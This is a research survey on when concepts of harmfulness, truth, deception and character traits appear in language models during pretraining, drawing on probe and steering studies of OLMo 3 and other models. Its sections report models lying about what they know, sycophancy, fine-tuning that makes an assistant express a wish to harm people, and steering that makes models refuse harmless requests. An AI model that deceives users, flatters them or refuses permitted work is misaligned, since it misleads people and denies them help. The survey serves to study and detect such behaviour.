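The team treats step 900,000 as late pretraining, but it is only 64 percent of the way through that stage. They have no checkpoint from the remaining 2.2 trillion tokens.

They read all 39 checkpoints at layer 15, near the middle of the network, because the general-harm direction had its highest AUROC there in the finished Instruct model. Using one layer makes the checkpoints comparable but favors the end of training. If an early checkpoint separates harmful from harmless requests best at layer 10, its score at layer 15 understates what the model has learned, and the later rise looks steeper than it was. AUROC on this kind of data also turned out to depend heavily on superficial cues, so layer 15 may have scored highest partly because those cues are easiest to read there.

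### What random weights can separate

On held-out prompts from BeaverTails and Alpaca, AUROC was about 0.9 at step 0 and stayed near the maximum for the rest of training. All seven categories followed almost the same curve. Because the model is untrained at step 0, the signal at that point can only come from the prompts.

An untrained transformer gives each word a random but fixed vector. Attention with random weights roughly averages the vectors of the preceding words, and the residual stream carries this average to later layers. The activation at layer 15 therefore still contains traces of the words in the prompt.

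Suppose that vectors have two numbers, and that the activation for a two-word prompt is the average of its word vectors. By chance, "steal" gets (4, 0), "write" gets (−2, 2), "car" gets (0, 2), "wallet" gets (2, −2), "poem" gets (2, 0) and "letter" gets (0, 4). The harmful training prompts "steal car" and "steal wallet" then have the activations (2, 1) and (3, −1), with a mean of (2.5, 0). The harmless prompts "write poem" and "write letter" have (0, 1) and (−1, 3), with a mean of (−0.5, 2). The direction is v = (3, −2). Four test prompts use new words with random vectors of their own:

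| Test prompt | Class | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| steal bike | harmful | (1, 1) | 1 |
| write song | harmless | (0, 2) | −4 |
| swipe bike | harmful | (−2, 0) | −6 |
| compose song | harmless | (1, 0) | 3 |

The direction ranks "steal bike" above "write song" because it was fitted to the vectors for "steal" and "write". It ranks "swipe bike" below "compose song" because the random vector for "swipe" is unrelated to the one for "steal". A different random draw could have ordered that pair correctly, so accuracy over many such pairs would be at chance. In a trained model, the vector for "swipe" would probably lie near the one for "steal", and the direction would also work for the new words.

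Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so thousands of words can leave traces that hardly interfere. Averaging over 1,000 prompts cancels out the rare words and keeps the typical ones, which needn't be related to harm. If one dataset is mostly questions and the other mostly commands, "how" and "write" might be enough to tell them apart.

### The same shortcut in finished models

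In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) had already found this problem in finished chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained probes to tell malicious prompts from benign ones. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on new prompts from the datasets they were trained on. But probes trained on BeaverTails and Alpaca classified only 12 to 43 percent of the prompts in AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, as malicious.

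A classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored above 95 percent on most of the familiar datasets, nearly as well as the probes. Probes on the first layer reached 94 to 98 percent, although a model has hardly begun to combine words at that layer.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labeled 63 to 92 percent of these cleaned prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o also rephrased the cleaned prompts, the probes labeled 83 to 100 percent of them as benign, so they had apparently learned the typical phrasing of a harmful request. They had also learned its vocabulary, since they mislabeled as malicious 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

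The accuracy figures probably overstate the probes' failure. Each of these test sets contains only one class, so a probe with a badly placed cutoff can score near zero and still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. When asked directly, the chat models classified at least 96 percent of the prompts correctly. The models could therefore distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the probes had learned an easier distinction.

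### Testing the untrained model on matched prompts

Pace and colleagues ran these tests on the whole checkpoint series, keeping the directions from BeaverTails and Alpaca and changing only the test prompts. They scored the results by AUROC, which avoids the cutoff problem.

| Harmful test prompts | Harmless test prompts | AUROC at the earliest checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Alpaca | about 0.9 |
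| BeaverTails, reworded | Alpaca, reworded | 0.6 to 0.8 in some categories, near the ceiling for violence and privacy |
| MaliciousInstruct | several other benign datasets | unexpectedly high at some checkpoints |
| AdvBench or HarmBench | the same prompts, cleaned | near chance at step 0 |
| AdvBench or HarmBench | the same prompts, cleaned and rephrased | elevated again |

For the reworded set, a language model rewrote each test prompt with different vocabulary but the same meaning. The rewording lowered the early scores in some categories, though not to chance. In an earlier draft, the team suggested that the model might capture violence and privacy by meaning more easily. In the final version, they rightly give more weight to a shortcut in the data, since an untrained model can't capture anything by meaning.

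The rewriting instructions may have left such a shortcut in place. They required the reworded harmful prompts to match the average length and punctuation of the harmful training prompts, but set no such condition for the harmless ones. If BeaverTails and Alpaca prompts differ in length, the reworded ones probably still do.

The clearest result came from the cleaned prompts, which paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one of the same structure. The untrained model separated the pairs only weakly. The draft gives it an AUROC of 0.5 to 0.7, though "near chance" is a little generous because 0.7 is well above guessing. AUROC then rose through training, roughly as expected if the model were learning something relevant. When the harmless partners were also phrased differently, the high early scores returned, which shows how easily a direction picks up sentence form.

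The rise on cleaned prompts is the report's best evidence that pretraining adds to the harmfulness signal. But a harmful prompt and its cleaned partner still differ in the harmful word. As with the compositional moral pairs in OLMo 2, the improvement may only show that a trained model groups alarming words such as "grenade" and "bomb", whether or not it represents the purpose of the whole request. Testing the directions at each checkpoint on questions like the one about the Python process would help separate these two explanations.

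In one of two further checks, the team built a direction for truth from statements about cities. True and false statements about cities use much the same words, which leaves fewer shortcuts. This direction started well below the ceiling and rose during pretraining, so a high start isn't a general feature of difference-in-means directions.

In the other check, they randomly swapped the labels of the training prompts 20 times, computed a new direction each time and tested it against the true labels. The mean AUROC was 0.51, but at later checkpoints individual runs scored far above or below that. The team takes this as a sign that even random labels can look separable in a well-organized model. It seems more likely that high scores occur when the random labels happen to agree slightly with the true ones. If 52 percent of one random group is harmful and 48 percent of the other, the difference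 between their means is 4 percent of the true direction plus noise. Late in training, prompts of the same class probably lie so close together, relative to the gap between classes, that even this 4 percent outweighs the noise.

### How the categories relate

To compare directions, the team used cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The similarity between each category and general harm changed sharply between step 0 and about step 1,000, then stayed mostly flat for the rest of pretraining. Drug abuse, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence formed a fairly tight cluster. Hate speech and discrimination were further from this cluster, and privacy stayed furthest from the other categories. The team concludes that the categories share a component but do not merge into a single harmfulness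 direction.

The design guarantees part of this shared component. All seven directions start from the same Alpaca mean, so we can write each one as

v(category) = s + d(category)

where s is the difference between the average harmful prompt and the average Alpaca prompt, and d is the category's own deviation from the harmful average. Anything that sets BeaverTails apart from Alpaca, including phrasing and length, goes into s and therefore into every category's direction. Similarity to general harm is also bound to be positive in most cases, because that direction is roughly the average of the seven. Seven directions of equal length, all at right angles to one another, would each have a similarity of 1/√7, or about 0.38, with their average.

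The categories were already partly grouped at step 0, before training, when the grouping could only have come from the prompts. Training then changed the grouping, with the largest changes between step 0 and step 100,000. It remains unclear whether privacy is separate from the other categories because the model treats it as a different kind of harm or because people phrase privacy requests differently.

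Studies of other models make the general conclusion more plausible. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) describes harmfulness as a low-dimensional space that combines the directions of many subconcepts. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that harmfulness directions in chat models varied between risk categories, while refusal directions were more alike.

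### Blocks in training and the jump at fine-tuning

The team also compared the general-harm direction across checkpoints. Similarity was high within each of three periods (early to middle pretraining, late pretraining up to the base model, and post-training) and dropped between them. The other categories showed nearly the same pattern. The mean activation for harmless prompts shifted at the same points in training as the means for harmful prompts, which suggests that the whole activation space was changing and that little of the change was specific to harm.

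The largest single shift came between the base model and the SFT checkpoint. The team didn't know how many training steps separated the two, so they couldn't rule out that a long stretch of training explained the shift. According to the model card *OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT Training Checkpoints*, fine-tuning for the Instruct model starts from the fine-tuned Think model, OLMo 3's reasoning variant, and takes about 3.4 billion tokens. OpenEuroLLM's model card *OLMo-3-7B-Think-SFT Training Checkpoints* lists 45.4 billion tokens for the Think run.

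The team probably used the Instruct branch's SFT checkpoint. If so, the shift happened over two fine-tuning runs and about 49 billion tokens. Neighboring checkpoints after step 100,000 are more than eight times as many tokens apart, yet the directions changed less between them, so the amount of text can't explain the shift. The model had also seen instructions before fine-tuning, since they make up 6 percent of the midtraining data, according to Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B*.

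The prompt format might explain some of it. Chat models normally receive a prompt inside a template that marks where the user's turn begins and ends. If the tuned checkpoints received the prompts in that template and the base model didn't, the template alone would have shifted the activations. The team doesn't state which format they used.

Despite the jump, directions from fairly early in pretraining still worked on the tuned models. The team took directions from several checkpoints and applied each one unchanged to all the others. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 separated the two datasets throughout pretraining but separated them less well after post-training. Directions from about step 80,000 (336 billion tokens) onward worked on both later pretraining checkpoints and tuned models. Directions from the tuned models also worked on pretraining checkpoints from around that step onward.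 Post-training therefore seems to adapt an existing distinction. However, this test used the original BeaverTails and Alpaca prompts, so the distinction may largely be one between the two datasets.

The team doesn't know what changes around step 80,000. The model may just be growing competent in general. In *How2Everything* (2026), OLMo 3 7B's score on a benchmark of how-to procedures rose from 4.1 at step 14,000 to 12.4 at step 71,000 and 16.0 at step 141,000. Over the rest of pretraining it gained less than 6 points.

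### Steering and refusal

A direction that only separates two datasets should have little systematic effect on the model's behavior. To test for such an effect, Pace and colleagues took directions from six checkpoints across training and added them to the Instruct model's activations while it answered a mix of harmful and harmless questions. Another language model judged whether each answer was a refusal, a coherent reply or nonsense. Without an added direction, the model refused about 31 percent of the questions.

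Directions from the earliest checkpoints mostly broke the output. Rescaling them to suit the size of the model's activations didn't make them control refusal reliably, so their length wasn't the only problem. Small doses of directions from about step 100,000 onward changed the refusal rate modestly and in a predictable direction, without producing much nonsense. Directions from the tuned checkpoints had much larger effects. In Amber, by contrast, a truthfulness vector from halfway through pretraining worked about as well on the tuned model as the tuned model's own vector. Persona vectors, which represent character traits, can steer the same OLMo 3 model even when they are taken from much earlier checkpoints.

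Pushing toward harmfulness raised refusals steeply, in some cases until the model refused nearly every question, while pushing away from it lowered them only a little. Part of this difference comes from the baseline refusal rate of 31 percent, which can rise by 69 points but fall by only 31. The team reports no control with a random vector of the same length, but a general disturbance wouldn't normally raise refusals in one direction and lower them in the other.

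Refusal is also an imperfect measure of harmfulness. A model can recognize a request as harmful and answer it anyway, or refuse a harmless one because of how it sounds. Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal in three chat models by computing a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the last token of the template that follows it. In Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. When the models wrongly refused harmless requests, the activations at the end of the instruction still resembled those for other harmless requests, so the signal there didn't just reflect the decision to refuse.

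Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94 percent of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100 percent. A refusal rate alone therefore can't show whether a steering vector has changed the model along the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction.

Zhao and colleagues distinguished the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction by adding a question to each request. The question asked whether the request could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. When they steered harmless requests along the harmfulness direction, the model began to answer "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", which is correct for a harmless request but also sounds like a refusal. If a vector from a pretraining checkpoint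 of OLMo 3 changed the answer to "Certainly", that would be better evidence of a harmfulness concept than any rise in refusals.

Harmfulness and refusal are strongest at different tokens, so the token a direction is taken from also matters. Pace and colleagues don't state which token they used. If it was the last template token, their directions from the tuned models may largely represent refusal, and that alone could make those directions steer refusals better than directions from pretraining.

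The tendency to refuse also changes during post-training. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a study of OLMo 3 7B Instruct, found that safety-related values increased during SFT and decreased during DPO, mostly because the model became less likely to refuse. The refusal rate that Pace and colleagues used as their measure therefore depends on both how the developers tuned the model and how well it recognizes harm.

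## Truth and honesty: when a model comes to separate true from false statements

A true statement and a false one can differ by a single name, so truth allows cleaner tests than harmfulness. But "honesty" can mean several things. If a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", it may never have learned the fact. Its activations may instead mark Canberra as correct while it writes Sydney because that mistake is common in web text. Or it may write Sydney to mislead the reader. We therefore have to ask separately whether a model represents which statements are true, whether its output matches that representation, and whether it intends to deceive.

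*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of lying that doesn't require guessing at intentions. A model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false, and its beliefs are whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. By this definition, a model that never learned Australia's capital isn't lying when it answers Sydney.

Researchers can test any pretraining checkpoint for a representation of truth, because they only have to feed it statements and read its activations. They can also test for honesty in a limited sense, by comparing a probe's reading with the model's continuation. But a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the model is dishonest, because a base model imitates web text, including its falsehoods.

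Deception is much harder to test for, because a base model has no fixed speaker whose beliefs could differ from its words. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) notes that even the convention that "I" means the user and "you" means the model comes from post-training. Its base-model test therefore had to replace "I believe the answer is" with a plain statement of the wrong answer.

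### Why predicting text could produce a truth signal

Nobody labels pretraining text as true or false, so it isn't obvious why a model should track the difference. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models do so because false statements tend to occur near other false statements. If a page claims that the moon landing was a hoax, its next claim may well be that the Earth is flat. A model that registers the first claim as false can better predict the second.

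The test used a toy language with 512 subjects and 512 attributes. Each subject has one correct attribute, just as France has one capital, Paris. A training example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise the program that generates the data draws both at random. The first attribute is therefore usually true, and whether it is true almost always predicts whether the second one will be.

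Suppose ρ is 0.99. A model that has memorized every fact but ignores the first attribute should give the correct second attribute a probability of about 0.99 and spread the remaining 0.01 over all 512. In a false sequence, the attribute that actually comes next then has a probability of about 1 in 51,200. A model that checks the first attribute can raise this to 1 in 512, and it can be nearly certain of the correct attribute in true sequences. Measured in bits (the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability), checking saves 6.64 bits on each false sequence and 0.014 on each true one, or 0.08 on average. With very many attributes, the average saving is

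saving = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

| Share of true sequences (ρ) | Saving in bits per example |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 99.9% | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0 |

The team trained a transformer with a single attention layer on this language, with ρ at 0.99. Within 1,000 batches of 128 examples, it had memorized the facts and predicted the correct attribute with near certainty, even in false sequences. A linear probe could not separate true sequences from false ones for thousands more batches, until they became linearly separable quite abruptly after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident about the second attribute when the first was false.

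### How the toy model checks a fact

A simpler version of the model, with fixed word vectors and attention spread evenly over the tokens, shows how this works. For "France", the attention layer learns to add "Paris" and subtract "France", and it learns the reverse for "Paris". After "France Paris", these terms cancel. After "France Rome", they leave plus Paris, minus France, plus Italy and minus Rome.

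The next step in the model, normalization, divides the vector by its length. Suppose that every sequence's vector also has a component of size 1 that marks the position in the text, and that each leftover piece has size 1 too. In the true sequence, the vector has length 1, so the marker stays at 1. In the false one, the length is √(1 + 4), or about 2.24, so the marker shrinks to 0.45. A linear probe can detect this difference. The same rescaling makes the next prediction sharper after a true statement than after a false one. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that without normalization, no linear probe could separate the two cases at the first attribute in this simple version.

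The mechanism also explains why the model memorizes facts before it separates true statements from false ones. It can't identify "Rome" as wrong until it can retrieve "Paris" from "France".

The encoding appeared later when a higher share of sequences was true, as we would expect, because it then reduced the loss by less. It still appeared when 99.9 percent of sequences were true, but never at 100 percent. In that case, the model learned to attend only to the second subject, so information about the first pair no longer reached the position where the model made its prediction.

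But when the team fixed the attention so that the model couldn't ignore the first pair, an encoding appeared even at 100 percent. The saving is zero in that case, so it can't be the whole explanation. The first pair probably interfered with the prediction, and canceling it out helped. So a truth signal can arise as a by-product of memorization in a model that has never seen a false statement.

### From the toy to real text

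The argument from savings holds only if false statements cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues checked this in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labeled how factual each event was. About 2.1 percent of the events were labeled certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support, because the labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened. "The company did not close the plant" is a true sentence about an event that didn't occur, so the result may only show that negations cluster.

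They also trained small but more standard transformers on English sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts, again pairing true sentences with true ones and false with false. As in the toy model, memorization came first and the linear encoding later. But each model saw only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment doesn't show that a single direction would separate true from false statements across several kinds.

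Llama 3 8B, a pretrained model, responded to false context as the hypothesis predicts. After two false sentences about which languages people speak, it gave the correct answer in a third sentence a probability 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. Adding a difference-in-means vector for truth at layer 11 made the correct answer more likely again. The team didn't compare this vector with a random one, so the steering result is only suggestive. Still, the model evidently had the correct answer available and gave it a lower probability because the preceding sentences were false. This gap between what the model represents and what it outputs requires no intention to mislead.

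They followed the process through the training of Pythia 6.9B. Each prompt put a factual statement after a context that was either entirely true or entirely false. They measured how often the model completed the statement correctly, how much less certain it was after a false context than after a true one (the entropy gap), and how well a probe could tell the two contexts apart.

| Step | Tokens seen | Correct completions | Entropy gap | Probe AUROC |
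|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 2B | 1% | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 6B | 24% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 21B | 55% | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 84B | 73% | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 80,000 | 168B | 82% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 300B | 88% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

Unlike the harmfulness directions in OLMo 3, the probe failed on the untrained model, so word cues don't seem to explain its later success. However, some values were as low as 0.38, well below 0.5, which suggests that the estimates are noisy.

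The team sees a resemblance to the toy model's two phases here, though with a more gradual second phase. The resemblance is faint, because correct completions, the entropy gap and the probe mostly rose together. By step 10,000, correct completions had covered 63 percent of their total rise, the entropy gap 55 percent and the probe (measured from 0.5) 50 percent. At step 3,000, the entropy gap was ahead of the other two. The team found no sign that normalization produced the separation in Pythia.

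A real model is trained on new facts throughout pretraining, which may blur the phases. Each fact could go through memorization and then truth encoding at a different time, so the average across facts would look smooth. Grouping the facts by when the model first completes them correctly would test this.

### Truth-probe error in OLMo 3

Wu and Wei (2026) ran a much larger test in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, using 1.15 million statements they built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The statements come in pairs that differ only in the answer. In one pair, for example, Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army according to one statement and in the United States Marine Corps according to the other. The false answer is always the true answer for someone or something else. The statements cover 37 relations, such as birthplace, employer's location or spouse. The relations in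 the test set don't appear in the training set, so a probe can't succeed by learning which birthplaces sound right.

They report probe error, which is 1 − AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 0. The figures below are for a linear probe trained on a million labels.

| Checkpoint | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | 0.286 (step 10,000) | 0.177 (step 15,000) |
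| End of the main pretraining stage | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of midtraining | 0.105 | not measured |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| Final post-trained model | 0.096 | 0.062 |

The earliest 7B checkpoint had been trained on about 42 billion tokens. Moral-word probes on the smaller OLMo 2 model had leveled off long before that point, but the truth probe's error fell by almost half between that checkpoint and the end of the main stage. The first 32B checkpoint had been trained on about three times as many tokens as the first 7B one, so the difference between the two models in the top row isn't due to size alone.

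The short midtraining stage lowered the 7B error by another 30 percent. The better data or the falling learning rate could explain this.

The test format is another possible cause of the improvement. Wu and Wei present every statement as a user's message in a chat template and read the activation at the template's last token. The instructions in the midtraining data may teach a model to carry a message's content forward to the point where an answer would begin. Some of the improvement would then come from a change in where the truth signal is available. Testing the same checkpoints on the statements without the chat template, and reading the activation at each statement's last token, would settle this.

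We also shouldn't attribute the whole series to the growth of a truth concept, because the probe's error falls when the model learns more facts, even if the model represents truth the same way as before. Wu and Wei deliberately included obscure subjects as well as famous ones, and a probe can't identify the false statement about Bruce Darnell unless the model has learned something about him. To separate factual learning from changes in how the model represents truth, researchers could score the probe only on facts that the checkpoint completes correctly.

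A model can also guess whether some of the statements are true. A film called *Kahin Aar Kahin Paar* is more likely to be in Hindi than in Korean, even if the film never appeared in the model's training data. Wu and Wei found that spelling alone partly reveals the answer for two of the test relations. On given names, a classifier that uses only the text reaches an AUROC of 0.85.

### The number of labels

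With only 1,000 labels, the error of the released base models rises from 0.111 to 0.21 at 7B and from 0.072 to 0.15 at 32B. So few examples leave many directions that fit them equally well. For a more complex probe that reads all layers, Wu and Wei describe the effect with a simple formula:

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) · D₀ / (D + D₀)

Here D is the number of labels, the floor is the error with unlimited labels, and D₀ is the number of labels at which the probe's error is halfway between that of guessing and the floor. In the Qwen2.5 family, D₀ falls from 8,200 for the 0.5B model to 240 for the 72B model. For an OLMo 3 model of about 8B parameters, D₀ would be around 1,000.

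With small datasets, a probe's error can fall between checkpoints because the information about truth has become easier to find, even if the amount of information hasn't changed. Suppose the floor is 0.15 at two checkpoints but D₀ falls from 3,000 to 1,000 between them. The error of a probe trained on 1,000 labels then falls from 0.41 to 0.33.

Post-training seems to have an effect of this kind on OLMo 3 7B. It lowers probe error by about 14 percent with a million labels, but by 24 to 33 percent with 1,000 labels. Most of the gain is already present after supervised fine-tuning. These probes were all newly fitted, so they don't show whether a direction from pretraining still works after tuning, as the truthfulness vector from Amber still did.

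### Why an easy test hides progress

Suppose one checkpoint has learned 40 percent of the facts in a test and a later one has learned 80 percent. If the pairs contain no other cues, a probe ranks the learned facts correctly and guesses on the rest, so it gets 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 70 percent of the pairs right at the earlier checkpoint and 90 percent at the later one. Now suppose that in another test, the wording reveals the answer in 95 percent of the pairs and only the remaining 5 percent require knowledge. The probe then scores 98.5 percent and 99.5 percent at the same two checkpoints. The model has learned just as much, but the 1-point difference could be mistaken for noise.

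Many public datasets are closer to the second case. Wu and Wei tested a classifier that uses only single words and two-word phrases on 14 safety datasets, and its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. On half of the datasets, a probe on Qwen2.5 7B reached an AUROC of 0.90 with just 32 labels. The flat curves for TruthfulQA on Amber may have a similar cause.

Including both famous and obscure facts also helps, because a model probably learns the capital of France long before it learns which army a minor television personality served in. A test of only famous facts stops measuring progress once the model has learned them, but obscure facts leave the model something to learn at every stage. The held-out relations make the test harder, because the probe needs a direction that works for many kinds of facts.

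Applying the arithmetic of the first test in reverse to OLMo 3 7B gives an estimated share of learned facts of about 43 percent after 10,000 steps, 70 percent at the end of the main stage and 78 percent in the base model. These figures are very rough because some statements can be guessed and the probes are imperfect, but they give a better sense of the change than a rise in AUROC from 0.71 to 0.89.

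### Deception has no checkpoint series yet

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have probed pretraining checkpoints for deception or dishonest intent, though an older paper or a forum post may have done so. The closest study is *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), which tracks how a model's tendency to agree with the user changes from pretraining to post-training. Sycophancy isn't necessarily deceptive, because a model can agree with a false claim without knowing that it's false.

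Some studies compare finished models of different sizes, and their results conflict. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. The probes were at chance on models of 1.5 billion parameters and reached 70 to 80 percent accuracy above 7 billion. But in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), a probe on a model of 1 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.999. The model size at which probes can detect deception evidently depends on the test, and the training step probably would too.

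The usual recipe for training such probes would also fail on early checkpoints. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses default training data in which a tuned Gemma 2 model is instructed to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, then makes the same statement in both cases. Only the instruction differs, so a probe could score well even on random weights by picking up the word "deceptive". A fully pretrained base model would do better than random weights, but the probe might still show only that the model had processed the instruction.

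Even in tuned models, instructed deception is a poor stand-in for spontaneous deception. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that models that readily follow an instruction to deceive don't necessarily deceive when they only have an incentive to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compared the two in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The directions for the two kinds of deception had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, far above chance. Probes trained on spontaneous deception worked almost perfectly on instructed deception, but probes trained on instructed deception did worse on spontaneous deception. A base model could at most provide examples of instructed deception, the weaker training data, because it has no goals in a conversation that an incentive could appeal to.

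Comparing lies with true replies that have the same wording might also work on pretraining checkpoints. Al Zami and colleagues studied cases in which a tuned model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. Flagging every denial of knowledge already gives an AUROC of 0.916 on Llama 3.3 70B, because the honest replies are worded differently. They therefore looked at replies that all read "I do not know the answer", some of them lies and some true. Directions based on having the model play deceptive and honest roles mostly did no better than random directions at separating the two.

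A direction based on knowledge did better. To compute it, the team took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, placed the same scripted denial after each, and took the difference between the two sets' mean activations. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of four models, and narrowly on a third. However, it may reflect differences in the questions rather than in what the model knows, since a text classifier could tell the two sets apart 95 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time in a replication with better-matched questions.

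The researcher writes both the question and the denial, so a checkpoint wouldn't have to follow instructions or play a role. Each checkpoint would need its own set of questions, because early checkpoints can answer far fewer of them. Testing a series of checkpoints this way could show when a model's activations begin to register that it knows an answer even though the text in its context contradicts this. A model would need this ability to lie, but the tests wouldn't show whether it would ever write the denial itself.

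## Character traits in OLMo 3 and Apertus: persona vectors from the first percent of pretraining

A base model has no fixed persona and can write as many different characters, including cruel and flattering ones. Persona vectors are directions in a model's activations that represent such traits. Researchers mostly use them on finished assistants, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes them as a way to monitor and control traits without retraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for them throughout the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B and found the first usable ones after 12.6 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent of the run.

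### The persona selection model

Their search tests part of a theory about where an assistant's character comes from. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) claim in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas (real people, fictional characters, AI systems), because predicting a character's next words requires some representation of that character's aims and beliefs. They claim that post-training then refines one of these personas, the Assistant, which users mostly interact with.

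If this is right, a training example changes the Assistant according to the kind of character who would write it. When developers fine-tune a model to slip insecure code into its answers, it may start to express a wish to harm people, since a malicious character is more likely to write such code. The same answers don't have this effect when the prompts openly ask for insecure code, because a helpful character would then write them too. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on stories about human characters can also give the Assistant those characters' traits.

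Marks and colleagues are unsure how much the theory explains. Representations that form in pretraining may be easier to interpret than those that form later, in which case current methods would mostly find evidence for the theory. Post-training also changes more than the text the model writes as the Assistant. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a user's message in which a coin flip decided between a maths problem and a request to help poison a water supply. It chose the outcome that led to the maths problem 88 percent of the time and the other outcome 1 percent of the time. Across 50 versions of this test, the base model mostly gave the two outcomes near-even odds.

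They also give an example of deception without a deceitful character. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could simulate someone who knows the results and lies, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. No character is lying in the second case, though the user gets the same false impression.

The theory requires base models to represent character traits before post-training, but it doesn't specify how early in pretraining this should happen.

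### Extracting a trait without instructions

Chen and colleagues developed persona vectors in 2025 for instruction-tuned models, which they simply told to be evil or harmless. A base model doesn't reliably follow such instructions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore rewrote them as descriptions of a man called Alex and turned the questions into unfinished sentences. For each trait, they proceeded as follows:

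1. They wrote five pairs of descriptions. In one pair for evil, Alex wants only to make others suffer, or has a strong ethical compass.
2. They followed each description with one of 20 openings, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside", and had the model write up to 64 more tokens.
3. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and for coherence. They discarded continuations that didn't pass 50 on both.
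4. They averaged the activations over the generated tokens at one layer and took the difference in means between continuations with the trait and those with its opposite.

To test the vector, they had the model continue 20 new openings ten times each, without any description of Alex, and added the vector to the residual stream during generation. The steering effect is the average trait score with the vector minus the average score without it.

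They rescaled the vector v to a fixed fraction c of μ, the average length of the activations in the model they were steering. Suppose μ is 10 at an early checkpoint and 40 at a late one, and v has a length of 5. Adding v unscaled would shift the early activations by 50 percent of their average length but the late ones by only 12.5 percent. The early model would then look easier to steer even if both represented the trait equally well. With c = 0.5, the shift is 5 in the early model and 20 in the late one, half the average length in both.

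### When the vectors start to work

The team studied four traits: evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humor. They used 17 checkpoints, ten of them from the first 126 billion tokens. At 4.2 billion tokens, the model's text was too incoherent to use. At 8.4 billion, it was either still incoherent or didn't show the trait. The team could first extract vectors for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness at the third checkpoint. The table gives steering effects in points on the judge's 100-point scale, with asterisks marking those that were not statistically significant.

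| Tokens seen | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6B | 9.7 | 12.1 | 16.9 | no vector |
| 21B | 8.7* | 8.8* | 13.6 | 1.2* |
| 29B | 20.4 | 17.5 | 11.8 | 2.0 |
| 84B | 18.6 | 7.6* | 25.6 | 5.3 |
| 415B | 15.6 | 42.5 | 27.1 | 4.7 |
| 2.97T | 17.6 | 13.6 | 25.4 | 8.2 |
| 5.93T | 19.0 | 30.4 | 32.0 | 8.9 |
| 6.08T (base model) | 16.5 | 16.2 | 38.1 | 5.3 |

The team concludes that each trait emerges at its own point in pretraining and has its own maximum strength. The evidence for different starting points comes almost entirely from humor, since the other three traits emerged at the same checkpoint. The team also describes evil as near its maximum by about 12 billion tokens, but its effect doubled between 12 and 29 billion. Impoliteness kept growing until the end of pretraining.

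Sycophancy rose from 7.2 points at 210 billion tokens to 42.5 at 415 billion, then fell to 13.6 by 2.97 trillion. Swings of this size may largely be noise, because there were only 20 test openings and each vector came from a new set of generated texts, so the model probably didn't acquire the trait and then lose it.

As controls, the team steered five of the checkpoints with random vectors of the same length and with vectors computed after randomly swapping the labels of the texts. The controls had effects near zero, and the persona vectors' effects were three to ten times larger, so an arbitrary disturbance doesn't explain the results. The controls don't rule out that a vector for hostility or violence in general would raise the evil score as much as the evil vector did, and nobody has tried one.

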